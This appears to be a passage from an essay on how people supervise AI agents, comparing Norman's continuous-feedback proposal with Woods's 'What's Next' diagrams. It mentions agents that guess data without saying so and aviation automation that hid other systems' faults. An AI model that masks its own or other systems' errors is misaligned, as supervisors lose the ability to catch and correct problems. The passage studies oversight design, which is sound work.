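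Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its finished output and need to supervise the work as it happens. Pausing the agent allows this only if the person is given something to judge. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described long exchanges with an AI that consisted mainly of replies such as "yes" and "this did not work, fix this". The prompt "Continue?" invites the same kind of reply, so it is more useful to show the user what to check, for example with "I could not find the youth price and have estimated it".

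Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted more such questions, preferably all at once. They also wanted to suggest alternatives rather than only accept or reject the agent's proposal, and to go back to a faulty step, correct it and continue from there. Being able to correct a faulty step would help people recover from errors even if they found no more of them than before.

### Continuous feedback and coordination

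In *Problem of Automation*, Norman (1990) proposed that machines should give the continual, appropriate feedback that people naturally give one another. He thought automation should become either intelligent enough to do this or less intelligent than it was.

His examples mostly involve one crew and one machine that doesn't display all its information, while Woods is concerned with many people and machines whose actions affect one another. In the 18 aviation events, some automated systems hid the faults of others, or compensated for them until the aircraft was in a state even harder for crews to recover from. Continuous comments from every system could add to the overload that Woods warns about.

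Woods proposes "What's Next" diagrams, which show what each automated system is about to do. Suppose one agent updates a charity's donor list and a second emails everyone on it. Under Norman's approach, the first agent would report that it was guessing more and more addresses. Woods's diagram would show that the second agent was due to email the whole list in ten minutes. A supervisor would want both, since the report reveals the problem and the diagram shows how long there is to fix it. Woods also wants people and machines to adapt before any of them reaches its limit, which requires each to know how close the others are to their limits.

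The two proposals differ most in how much work they require from designers. Designers can start with a single machine when adding Norman's feedback, but to diagram what happens next they need information from every system involved. Woods acknowledges that only custom-made examples of these diagrams exist so far, and that there are no tools for producing them at scale. He also cites a study in which an AI system's explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and machine, so designers would have to test whether supervisors who see these diagrams step in sooner.
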